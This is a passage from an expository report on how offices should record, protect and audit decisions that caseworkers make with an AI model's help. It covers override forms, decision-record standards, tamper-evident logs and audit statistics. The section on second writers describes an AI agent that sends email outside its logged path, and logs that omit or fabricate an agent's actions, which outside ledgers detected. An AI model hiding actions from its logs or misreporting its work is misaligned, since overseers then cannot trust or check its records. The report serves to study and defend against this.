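With more capable people, the same effort to discourage disagreement does harm. The orthopaedists in the spinal X-ray study were right 45 of the 54 times they kept their own reading. Deterring half of those decisions would have lost five correct readings for every error it prevented. Until an office knows which of these groups its caseworkers resemble, it has no basis for making disagreement harder.

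Asking for a reason on every claim would remove the imbalance between accepting and overriding, but a caseworker who reviews 320 claims a week has little time for it. Asking for a reason on every override and a random tenth of acceptances would still make overriding more work. A fairer method would be to have the software pick 32 of the 320 claims at random and tell the caseworker, before each one opens, that it needs a reason whether they accept or override. At a minute each, that adds about half an hour a week. Caseworkers will probably take more care over those 32 claims, so this sample cannot replace the random checks used to estimate the error rate.

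### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People can give a sincere reason that had little to do with their choice. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers picked the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

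In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

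Choosing between stockings or faces is trivial, whereas a caseworker with two conflicting documents can cite the conflict as a reason. Later work also suggests that how accurately people report their reasons depends on when and how they are asked. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work, but are much less reliable when they explain their behaviour afterwards. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment and found that people noticed far more often that their chosen photograph had been swapped if they had first been carefully interviewed about how they chose.

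This is a good argument for an office to collect reasons while the file is open. If a software fault stored "suspend payment" when the caseworker had clicked "request documents", the caseworker might fluently defend the suspension when an auditor asked about it six months later.

It is also safer to treat a reason as a statement about the claim than as a report of the caseworker's thinking. "The insurance numbers differ" is true or false regardless of why the caseworker wrote it. To find out whether caseworkers favour the action at the top of the list, the office has to vary the order, because it can't tell from the reasons they give.

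### Whether having to justify a choice improves it

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that being accountable improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will need to justify themselves, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People tend to give an audience what they know it wants, and to defend what they did once they have committed themselves.

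An office can easily fail to meet these conditions. If a manager often complains about overpayments, caseworkers know which reasons will please that manager. Recording a first judgment may also commit the caseworker to it, so that they spend the rest of the review defending it. The office can reduce that risk by labelling the first judgment as provisional and promising not to count changes of mind against anyone.

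First judgments can also be careless. In one online round of the RisCanvi experiment by Portela and colleagues, two groups who were going to see an algorithm's prediction made worse initial predictions than a group who were not. They scored 0.58 and 0.61, against 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that people may try less hard when they expect help, but the comparison group had only 17 members, and another round showed no consistent gap.

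The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not held accountable. Professional pilots in an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues showed no such benefit, perhaps because they already felt accountable.

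It also matters whether people must justify how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or answer for whether it turned out right (*outcome accountability*). Lerner and Tetlock's review favoured process accountability. But in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did help forecasters share useful knowledge with others.

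Unlike forecasters, who eventually find out what happened, a benefits office learns the truth about only some of its claims, and those are a biased sample. A later check may reveal an overpayment, but a claimant whose benefit was stopped by mistake may never appeal. Caseworkers held accountable only for known errors would therefore learn to favour suspending benefits. Process accountability, which judges how caseworkers reach their decisions, is the better choice for most claims, with outcomes also considered for claims the office has properly investigated.

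In the closest test with AI advice, a student writing experiment by Tao and colleagues, people accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. No group justified only rejections, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from treating both alike.

The kind of reason people record may matter more than how much they write. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence. Writing down a reason against their answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing one in favour did not. Most override forms ask only for a reason in favour of the person's choice.

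### A short form for the caseworker

For the 80 full reviews, the office could use a form with five entries.

| Field | Entry in the housing-benefit case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Request documents | Records a view before the evidence display opens |
| Fact that matters most | The insurance numbers differ | Gives an auditor something to look up |
| Strongest fact on the other side | The name and birth date match | Makes the caseworker look for contrary evidence |
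| Action | Request documents | Records the choice |
| Next step and date | Payslip due 9 December | Turns a promise into a task |

The caseworker picks both facts by clicking on the documents, and the action buttons work only after that. The form is the same for every action, so suspending payment takes as much effort as continuing it. The reply message contains the two facts instead of a general reason code. The caseworker can use a comment box to add anything the documents lack, such as a memory that somebody confused this claimant with a namesake last year.

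The caseworker must choose from the list of facts, but the list also includes "no single fact" and "no time to record a reason". Some caseworkers will overuse those options, as the Saudi doctors did. Choosing one honestly is still better than entering "CCCC" or "approved", and the office could learn from a high count that the form or the workload needs to change. The list should not include an option like "caseworker approved".

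When the caseworker enters the next step, the software sends the letter and sets a reminder. It later records separately in the claim whether the payslip arrived, so an auditor does not have to rely on the caseworker's word that somebody followed up.

The extra time seems manageable. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment spent about three extra minutes on eight decisions, or 22 seconds each. At that rate, 80 claims a week would take about half an hour more. Even a minute per claim would use only 80 minutes of the 20 hours that full reviews take.

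Nobody has tested this form, but the office could use the quick queue to test its main assumption. The software randomly selects 32 claims a week that require a reason, so after thirteen weeks the office will have 416 claims with reasons and 3,744 without. If the office has planted known false matches in both groups, it can compare how many the caseworkers catch in each.

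## Building and protecting the decision record

The software already stores the message, the reply and the documents for the claim, and the caseworker's form adds five entries. The full record has to make sense to somebody who was not there, perhaps years later, when the caseworker has left and the office has replaced the model.

### Ten questions for one record

Organisations usually keep the result of a decision and the evidence behind it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that they less often record who applied which rule to which material, and with what limits. Without that record, later readers may read too much into the result. For example, they could take "Documents requested about undeclared income" as a finding that the claimant hid income.

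Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- bound it, meaning see what others may rely on it for;
- re-derive it by applying the same rule to the same material, or see why that is impossible;
- challenge it.

Brandes then uses a removal test to derive ten questions. A question stays on the list if leaving it unanswered in the record would stop a reader from doing one of the four things. The table lists answers to all ten for the housing-benefit case, with an invented office rule.

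| Question | Answer in the housing-benefit case | Needed to |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | The matching program flagged payroll entry 8813 as possible undeclared income | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The name and birth date match, but the insurance number does not | Explain, bound |
| On what material did the office decide? | Payroll entry 8813, version 1, and the claim form, version 3 | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
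| Who decided? | Caseworker 17 | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Identity rule, version 2: if an identifier differs, request documents before changing a payment. The insurance numbers differ | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What resulted, and how long does it hold? | Payslip requested; payment continues until the office reviews the reply, due 9 December | All four |
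| What does the decision not establish? | That the wages are the claimant's, or that the claimant hid income | Bound |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Neither document changes; if the employer corrects the entry, the office reviews the claim again | Bound, challenge |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | Yes, from the rule and the two documents, but not the caseworker's view of which fact mattered most | Re-derive |
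| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | The claimant can tell the reviews team that the entry, the form or the rule is wrong | Challenge |

The messages between the office's systems contain the documents, the person and the choice, but not the rule, the limits on what the decision means or how to challenge it. The office can write most of these missing answers once for each common type of mismatch, so the caseworker does not have to type them.

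Standard text may not fit the particular decision. The template-generated example records that came with Brandes's format gave the same route of challenge for a disputed data label and for the approval of software. In a benefits office, a standard route of challenge is accurate if every claimant uses the same one, but a standard explanation of why the matter was unsettled would be worthless.

Some claims don't need such a record. If a payroll entry matches a job the claimant has already declared, there is no question to resolve, so a line in an event log is enough.

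### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

A record can be good or bad in four different ways, and Brandes separates them by what it takes to find out.

| Property | Meaning | What it takes to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other | Software |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough for the four uses | A reader |
| Fidelity | What the record contains about the decision is true | Evidence from outside the record |
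| Merits | The decision was right | Knowledge of the case and the rules |

A sufficient record must have adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it documents can be wrong. Brandes constructed two records to show the difference between a sufficient record and a correct decision.

One example is a false record of how an item in a dataset was labelled. In the true record, the labellers split two to one, a model suggested the minority's label, and a reviewer made the final decision. The false record changes the dissenting vote and the model's suggestion to agree with the majority. It passes every automated check and reads convincingly, and only a comparison with the labelling platform's log would expose it.

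The other record truthfully describes a mistake. A system flagged a change to a registered clinical trial under a rule that covers only changes made after enrolment began, although the trial had not yet started. This record also passes every check, but a reader who compares the stated rule with the listed dates can see that the rule didn't apply and where to send an objection. Similarly, if a caseworker had stopped the rent despite the identity rule, a truthful record would let the claimant's adviser find the error in a minute or two.

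### Tests on synthetic and real records

Brandes tested how much of this a schema can enforce, using a JSON schema he had written earlier for decision records. He made 164 copies of three synthetic records and put a single defect in each copy.

| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required top-level section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
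| A field deleted that the subject area requires | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

The schema even accepted a record with all 19 answer fields blank, so auditors may learn very little from an office's report that all its records are valid. Brandes designed three further checks to catch the remaining defects, and they did. The 164 copies therefore illustrate what each check can detect, but they do not show how often the checks would catch defects in real records.

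The real records came from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts and to file them in a public database. The database's format has 35 fields. They answer four of the ten questions fully and two partly. No field covers why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. (The person affected must receive information on redress separately.)

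Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms. Only two had free text that touched on any of those four questions. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, which he adopted partway through, the number was 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another explained that it had copied a date from elsewhere in the statement so that it could upload the form. Both entries resemble the "CCCC" that the hospital doctors typed to get past a compulsory box.

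The ten questions are for now a well-argued checklist, and the evidence for them is thin in places. Brandes wrote the questions, the schema, the synthetic records and the defects. A language model graded the 25 statements and he checked its grades, but no second person checked them independently. The database lists more than 4.7 billion statements, and all but two of the 25 date from a single day. He ran no user study, so nobody knows whether people explain or challenge decisions better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

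### What other formats leave out

Designers can borrow from several existing formats. Issue-based information systems, which date from 1970, record a planning debate as issues, positions and arguments. Architecture decision records are short documents in which software teams note a design choice, its context and its consequences. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, traces where data came from. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a record of an AI agent's reasoning, including what it tested and what is missing. The Decision Event Schema covers automated decisions and has three levels of detail, which an office might use to save storage.

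| Format | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-based information systems | Issues, positions, arguments for and against | Authority and rule, scope, limits, route of challenge |
| Architecture decision records | Context, decision, status, consequences, superseded decisions | Authority and rule, limits, route of challenge |
| PROV | Documents and data, what happened to them, who was responsible | Motives, quality of the decision, overrides |
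| TRACE | Claim, evidence, tests, failures, gaps, verdict | Authority, how long a decision holds, route of challenge |
| Decision Event Schema | Inputs, logic, linked systems, quality measures, overrides, times | Limits, how long a decision holds, route of challenge |

The Decision Event Schema comes closest to what a joint decision needs, because every record must indicate whether a person overrode the system. If someone did, the record must also contain the system's original output, the person's choice, the time, the person's role and identifier, and a reason. Solozobov wrote these rules to keep anonymous and unexplained overrides out of the log.

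The schema's fields fit the housing-benefit case awkwardly. The caseworker chose differently from the model but never saw its recommendation, so recording "yes" for an override would suggest that they had rejected advice. It is better to record a human decision without an override, which still requires a name and a reason. The office can store the 0.62 as the model's prediction, but it has to add its own field to show that the caseworker didn't see the score.

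The schema also repeats a familiar imbalance. When a person accepts a model's output, the record can pass validation without a reason or even the person's identifier.

Even a complete override entry has limits. A very short time between the output and the override may suggest rubber-stamping, but in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) concedes that such data alone cannot distinguish a considered override from a ceremonial one. He also notes that enough data to replay a decision may not be enough to evaluate it. An auditor might rerun the model on the same inputs, get 0.62 for suspension, and still not know whether anyone should use that model on possible namesakes.

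Facts that arrive later belong in new records linked to the original, which the schema seals. The payslip that arrives on 9 December therefore gets its own record. Akhtar and Freeman apply the same principle to argument graphs. Their record keeps the arguments a reviewer rejected, the original text of those the reviewer changed, and the scores before and after. An auditor can then recompute the outcome from the stored arguments without rerunning a language model.

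### Records of the whole process

A complete record of one claim would not show why the office bought this model or who decided that only 80 claims a week get a full review. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes *reviewability*, which means keeping suitable records at every stage so that others can examine both single decisions and the process that produces them. The approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether it reached the right answer.

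| Stage | What the benefits office would keep |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted the system, the contract, an assessment of the risk to tenants |
| Model building | Which past claims trained the model, test results, known errors on namesakes |
| Decision-making | Staff instructions, screen versions, the decision records, the letters and payments that followed |
| Investigation | Who examined the records, what they found and what the office changed |

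Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the decision-making stage show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. For instance, the instructions may allow fifteen minutes for a full review, while logged times show that most reviews take four minutes.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep only information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will ask for it. An adviser who receives 20,000 lines of system log about one claim is unlikely to find the line with the insurance number. Cobbe and colleagues leave record formats to future work, and Brandes offers the ten questions as a format for records of individual decisions.

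### Advice the system withheld

Ordinary logs record what a system did, so they often omit advice it prepared but held back. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that follows a person's screen, speech and clicks, and either helps, asks whether to help or stays silent. An audit view lists some of the times it stayed silent and why.

In a study of 16 people exploring a public dashboard of police data, seeing those entries helped them understand the silence and disagree with it. Some also changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that the assistant could follow them. The sessions were short and staged, so they do not show whether people would keep using such a view at work.

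The stored message in the housing-benefit case already lists the hidden probabilities and the reason for hiding them. The office also needs some record of the claims its matching program examined but did not flag. Without that, an auditor can count the false alarms among the 400 flagged claims but cannot estimate how many real cases the program missed. A random sample of the unflagged claims would be enough, and keeping details of every unflagged claimant would be hard to justify.

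Showing caseworkers the withheld score once the facts are known could teach them how often the model is wrong, but they may also learn to guess its recommendation.

### Making changes visible

Records are of little use in an audit if someone can rewrite them beforehand without leaving a trace. *Tamper-evident* logs make changes detectable, although they do not prevent them.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and with a good method even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, has so many possible codes that in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one.

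In a *hash chain*, each record's hash is calculated from the record itself and the hash of the record before it. In a toy version that is easy to work by hand, each record is the claim number followed by a digit for the action (1 for continuing payment, 2 for requesting documents, 3 for suspending payment). Its hash is the remainder after adding the previous hash and dividing by 97.

| Record | As a number | Previous hash | Hash |
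|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 20417, continue payment | 204171 | 0 | 83 |
| Claim 20418, request documents | 204182 | 83 | 80 |
| Claim 20419, suspend payment | 204193 | 80 | 88 |

Suppose somebody later changes the middle record to "suspend payment", which turns 204182 into 204183. The calculation now gives a hash of 81, but the log still contains 80, so a check fails. If the person replaces the 80 with 81, the third record fails the check instead, because its hash of 88 was calculated from 80. If they also recalculate the third hash, they get 89, and the chain is consistent again.

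A chain therefore does not protect against someone who controls the whole log and recalculates it. Giving the latest hash to an outsider makes such changes detectable. If the public audit office received 88 that evening, a chain that now ends in 89 must have been changed. A public timestamping service can also act as the outsider by signing a statement that the hash existed at a certain time. The outsider learns nothing about any claim. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be rewritten, so an office that sends its hash each night leaves up to a day's decisions unprotected.

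A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the entries. But if the office holds the signing key, it can also sign a rewritten chain.

Checking one old record in a chain means recalculating every record up to the next timestamp. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The office sends the root to the outsider. To prove later that one of a week's 400 records is unchanged, the office supplies that record and at most nine hashes. The auditor can recalculate the root from these without seeing the other 399 claimants' files.

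### What an intact log cannot show

Suppose the office states that a caseworker decided every suspension in November. That statement could be false even if the office's log contains 51 suspensions, each with a caseworker's name, and every hash and timestamp checks out.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compare two possible histories to prove that a log alone cannot establish whether caseworkers decided every suspension. In one, caseworkers decided all 51 suspensions and there were no others. In the other, the software also stopped a 52nd payment by itself and didn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, including the hashes. Any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both, so it can neither confirm nor refute the claim. A better hash would not help, because the missing suspension never reached the log. Sequence numbers reveal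 that someone deleted an entry, but not that the software never made one.

The office needs a *second writer*, a system that records the same events but is not controlled by the first system's operators. For suspensions, this is the payment system. If it shows 52 suspensions and the decision record shows 51, somebody has to explain the difference. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, an AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account.

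A mismatch can have several causes. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the email's log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues therefore judge a statement supported, contradicted or undecidable. One confirmed exception contradicts the statement, but supporting it requires records that would have shown any exception. If a storage fault destroyed the log that should contain an approval, the verdict is undecidable and the loss of the log is a separate failing.

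The office has to compare the decision log with payments in both directions, because a logged suspension with no change in payments is also a problem. Payment data cannot be used to find a missing decision to continue, since that decision leaves payments unchanged. To find those missing decisions, the office can compare its records with the matching program's list of 400 flagged claims. Neither comparison is worth much if the same supplier runs both systems being compared.

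Evidence from AI agents suggests that having a separate process keep a second record matters more than hashing. *Hearsay* (2026) studied the logs that agent software keeps about itself, alongside a ledger kept by a process the software does not control. One check looks for events in the ledger that are missing from the log, and a reverse check looks for log entries that are missing from the ledger. Zhao and colleagues report that a hash chain over the software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparing the log with the outside ledger caught all 28.

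Giving people more records does not replace such checks. In *Hearsay*, examiners who received both the ledger and the log answered no better than those who received only the log. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger entry proves that the agent produced those words, not that they were true. Similarly, the office's mail log can prove that the request for a payslip was sent, but not that the claimant received it.

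### Privacy and erasure

If the payroll entry turns out to belong to someone else with the same name, the office holds wage data on a person who never claimed housing benefit and who may well ask the office to delete it. Deleting the record would make the chain fail verification, but keeping it would mean holding personal data the office had no reason to collect.

The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the chain. Solozobov describes two ways to do this. The log can contain only a hash of the payroll entry, with the entry itself in a separate store where the office can delete it. Or the office can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Both methods leave the chain intact. He also recommends replacing staff names with pseudonyms.

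After a deletion, an auditor can still confirm that nobody altered the log but can no longer see what the caseworker saw. Hashing also may not hide the original data. If insurance numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion of them, so an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for a match. The office should mix a secret value into each hash and guard that value like a password.

The office should set a date for deleting records as well as a minimum time for keeping them. The Decision Event Schema has a field for the minimum, which some laws prescribe, but none for the deletion date. A sensible default is to keep the full record until the claimant can no longer challenge the decision, and after that only what the office needs to estimate error rates. Cobbe and colleagues add that the office should log who opens the records, since a file of claimants' finances and doubts about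 their honesty could do harm if misused.

### People who know the record will be read

Records also affect the people who write them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documenting their work.

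In 23 cases, respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Almost half (47%) said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another reported colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

The survey relied on online panel members' accounts of their own workplaces, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. Chappidi and colleagues also list subtler methods that people may use, such as delaying an entry, choosing a favourable category or avoiding activities that leave a record, but did not measure how often people use them.

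A tamper-evident log would reveal the mass edits, because both the change and its reversal would appear in it. It would not stop a caseworker from writing a convenient first entry, and may even encourage this, since people who know they can never correct an entry have a reason to make it vague. The office can reduce that pressure by letting caseworkers add a dated correction without penalty. Preventing misuse by managers is harder, because a log of first judgments, reading times and changes of mind is an obvious tool for ranking staff. If managers use it that way, caseworkers will learn to record whatever improves their ranking, and the office will lose its best evidence of how they decide.

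## Auditing joint decisions

An unaltered record can still describe a careless decision, so someone has to examine the decisions themselves. A *case reconstruction* establishes how one decision was made, while a *population audit* looks for patterns across hundreds or thousands of decisions. The claimant in the housing-benefit case needs a reconstruction because she can't learn from aggregate statistics why she received a letter asking for documents. The office also needs a population audit, because one careful decision is poor evidence that caseworkers usually notice a mismatched insurance number.

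### Reconstructing the housing-benefit case

Suppose the claimant complains in March 2027. The auditor checks the record against the hash held outside the office, then rebuilds the caseworker's screen from the saved screen version and the copy of the message sent to the caseworker's computer. The full message in the archive would be wrong to use because it contains the probabilities. The rebuilt screen should show both insurance numbers and the sentence about the mismatch. According to the caseworker's reply, the software displayed them at 10:03:14, two seconds after the first judgment, and the caseworker decided at 10:15:40, so the evidence was available for 12 minutes and 26 seconds before the decision.

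The auditor then reruns the same version of the model on the stored inputs, not on the office's live data, which will have changed since December. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The paper studied a period when a fault had produced some wrong scores. Some inputs were wrong because database queries had returned zeros, and others no longer matched because the facts of a case had changed, such as who was thought to have harmed the child. The researchers could not recreate the faulty scores and had to rely on the ones the county had stored, so an office that keeps the model but not its output may never learn what its staff saw.

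The auditor needs to check that each cited document exists in the cited version, contains what the screen showed, and supports the point. Here the auditor opens the payroll entry and the claim form and compares the numbers. Only the employer can confirm that the payroll entry is correct.

The caseworker's reason also has to fit what happened next. If the reason was "payslip requested", there should be a letter in the mail log, a reply and a second decision. Hospital doctors who promised to monitor a patient often failed this kind of check. If the payslip arrived on 9 December and nobody opened it until February, the request did little except take the claim out of the caseworker's queue.

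Some statements will remain open, and the auditor should mark them instead of guessing.

| Statement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed both insurance numbers | Saved screen and message copy | Supported |
| This screen did not reveal the 0.62 | Message copy | Supported |
| The model scored suspension at 0.62 | Stored score and rerun | Supported if the rerun agrees; otherwise only the stored score remains |
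| The numbers differ | Payroll entry and claim form | Supported |
| The office followed up | Mail log, payslip, later decision | Depends on what the auditor finds |
| The caseworker read both documents | Clicks on both documents | Likely, but nobody can re-derive it |
| The mismatch was the caseworker's real reason | The caseworker's own statement | Nobody can re-derive it |

Auditors may disagree about whether the decision was reasonable, because that is a matter of judgment. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 pieces of advice from language models after the fact, on qualities such as plausibility and how clearly the advice conveyed its basis. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Important cases therefore deserve two auditors who write down their views separately.

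Auditors should judge a decision before they learn how it turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked anaesthetists to rate the care in cases that were identical except for the outcome. The anaesthetists were much less likely to call the care appropriate when the patient's injury was permanent.

### Signals across many decisions

A population audit starts with counts that software can produce from the records. Every one of them can look alarming for an innocent reason.

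| Signal | Calculation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ recommendations shown | The advice was very good, or very bad |
| Time per case | Time from display to decision | The case was simple, or the person read the file elsewhere |
| Repeated reasons | Share of reasons with the same wording | Similar claims deserve similar reasons |
| Agreement by reviewer or group | Agreement rate for each, at similar scores | They had different cases, or few of them |
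| Known-answer cases | Errors caught ÷ errors planted | The planted cases were unusually hard or easy |
| Later outcomes | Decisions later found wrong ÷ decisions made | Only some decisions ever get tested |

An auditor can use these signals to decide where to look. The auditor can then usually tell which explanation of an unusual figure is right by reconstructing a random sample of the cases behind it.

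### Override rates

Combined with an estimate of the model's accuracy, the override rate gives a minimum number of missed errors. Suppose caseworkers see a recommendation on all 400 claims in a week. The model is wrong on 10% of them, and caseworkers override 2%. That makes 40 wrong recommendations and eight overrides. Even if every override concerns a wrong recommendation, the number that pass is at least

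40 − 8 = 32.

If caseworkers choose which claims to override no better than at random, about 39 of the model's 40 errors go uncorrected. The number of errors also limits how many overrides can be right. If caseworkers overrode 30% of this model's recommendations, or 120, at least 80 of those overrides would reject correct advice.

The minimum is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. If random checks put that rate between 2% and 8%, the minimum ranges from 0 to 24. Where the office has first judgments and known answers, the two reliance ratios are more informative.

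A very high override rate can be the system's fault. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Physicians overrode 92.9% of them, but only 7.3% of the alerts suited the patient, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. The sample came from alerts that physicians often overrode, so it is not typical, and agreement between the reviewers was only fair.

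An earlier study at the same hospital had put the override rate at 61.9%. One reason for the difference is that the earlier study used only the log, which counted a withdrawn prescription as an accepted alert. Many physicians then ordered the same drug again, which the later study counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours. A benefits auditor should likewise check whether a caseworker who accepted "continue payment" suspended the claim the next day.

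An auditor can also learn little about the system's influence from the override rate without knowing how often people would have disagreed with its advice had they not seen it. Two randomised trials provide that comparison for the Public Safety Assessment by randomly assigning whether the judge saw the tool's output. The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation to release the person without a payment or to set cash bail.

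*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. The table shows the share of all cases in each group in which judges departed from the tool's recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
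|---|---|---|
| Dane County: judge stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Dane County: judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Dane County: total | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah: judge stricter | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Utah: judge more lenient | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Utah: total | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Dane County's judges would have reached the same answer as the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so an auditor who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly think that they followed it in three-quarters of cases. Showing the tool raised agreement by about six percentage points in each place. This is consistent with Dyevre (2026), a review in *Man and Machine* that finds at most modest effects of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

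The direction of disagreement matters too, because a single override rate would not show that judges were mostly more lenient than the tool in Dane County and far stricter in Utah. A benefits office needs to count overrides that stop a payment separately from those that keep one going.

### Time per case

The best-known audit of review times came from journalists. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on internal documents from the health insurer Cigna. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", flagged bills where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

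300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor told reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, not as AI or an algorithm, and points out that it runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Nobody can open a patient's file and consider it in 1.2 seconds, so the timings are strong evidence that doctors did not review individual claims. They are much weaker evidence about how many denials were wrong, because a longer review would add little if the codes settle a claim.

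Patients sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. The court rejected that reading of the plans because a director who merely "pushes the button" leaves the decision to the algorithm. At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, so it has not found them proven. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

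Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had none for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. Because the letters were Cigna's own records, an auditor in the patients' position would want a source that Cigna did not control.

Time data are harder to interpret in ordinary cases. A long time may mean that the caseworker left the desk, and an average can hide rushed decisions. If half the claims in a queue take ten seconds each and the other half take five minutes and 50 seconds, the average is three minutes. It is better to time a few careful people reading the same screen, then count the decisions that took less time than the fastest of them. If the fastest reader needs 40 seconds, a caseworker who decided in ten seconds did not read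 both documents on that screen.

### Reasons, reviewers and groups

Repeated wording is suspicious only if it doesn't match the facts of the claims. Suppose 60 of the 80 full reviews in a week give "the insurance numbers differ" as the most important fact. If the numbers differ on all 60 claims, the repetition is harmless. If they differ on only 45, 15 records contain a false reason, and software can find them by comparing the numbers.

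Comparing reviewers can reveal problems that an office-wide average hides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges in a US city who could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

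NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the working paper, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release. The better judges reported paying more attention to facts the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

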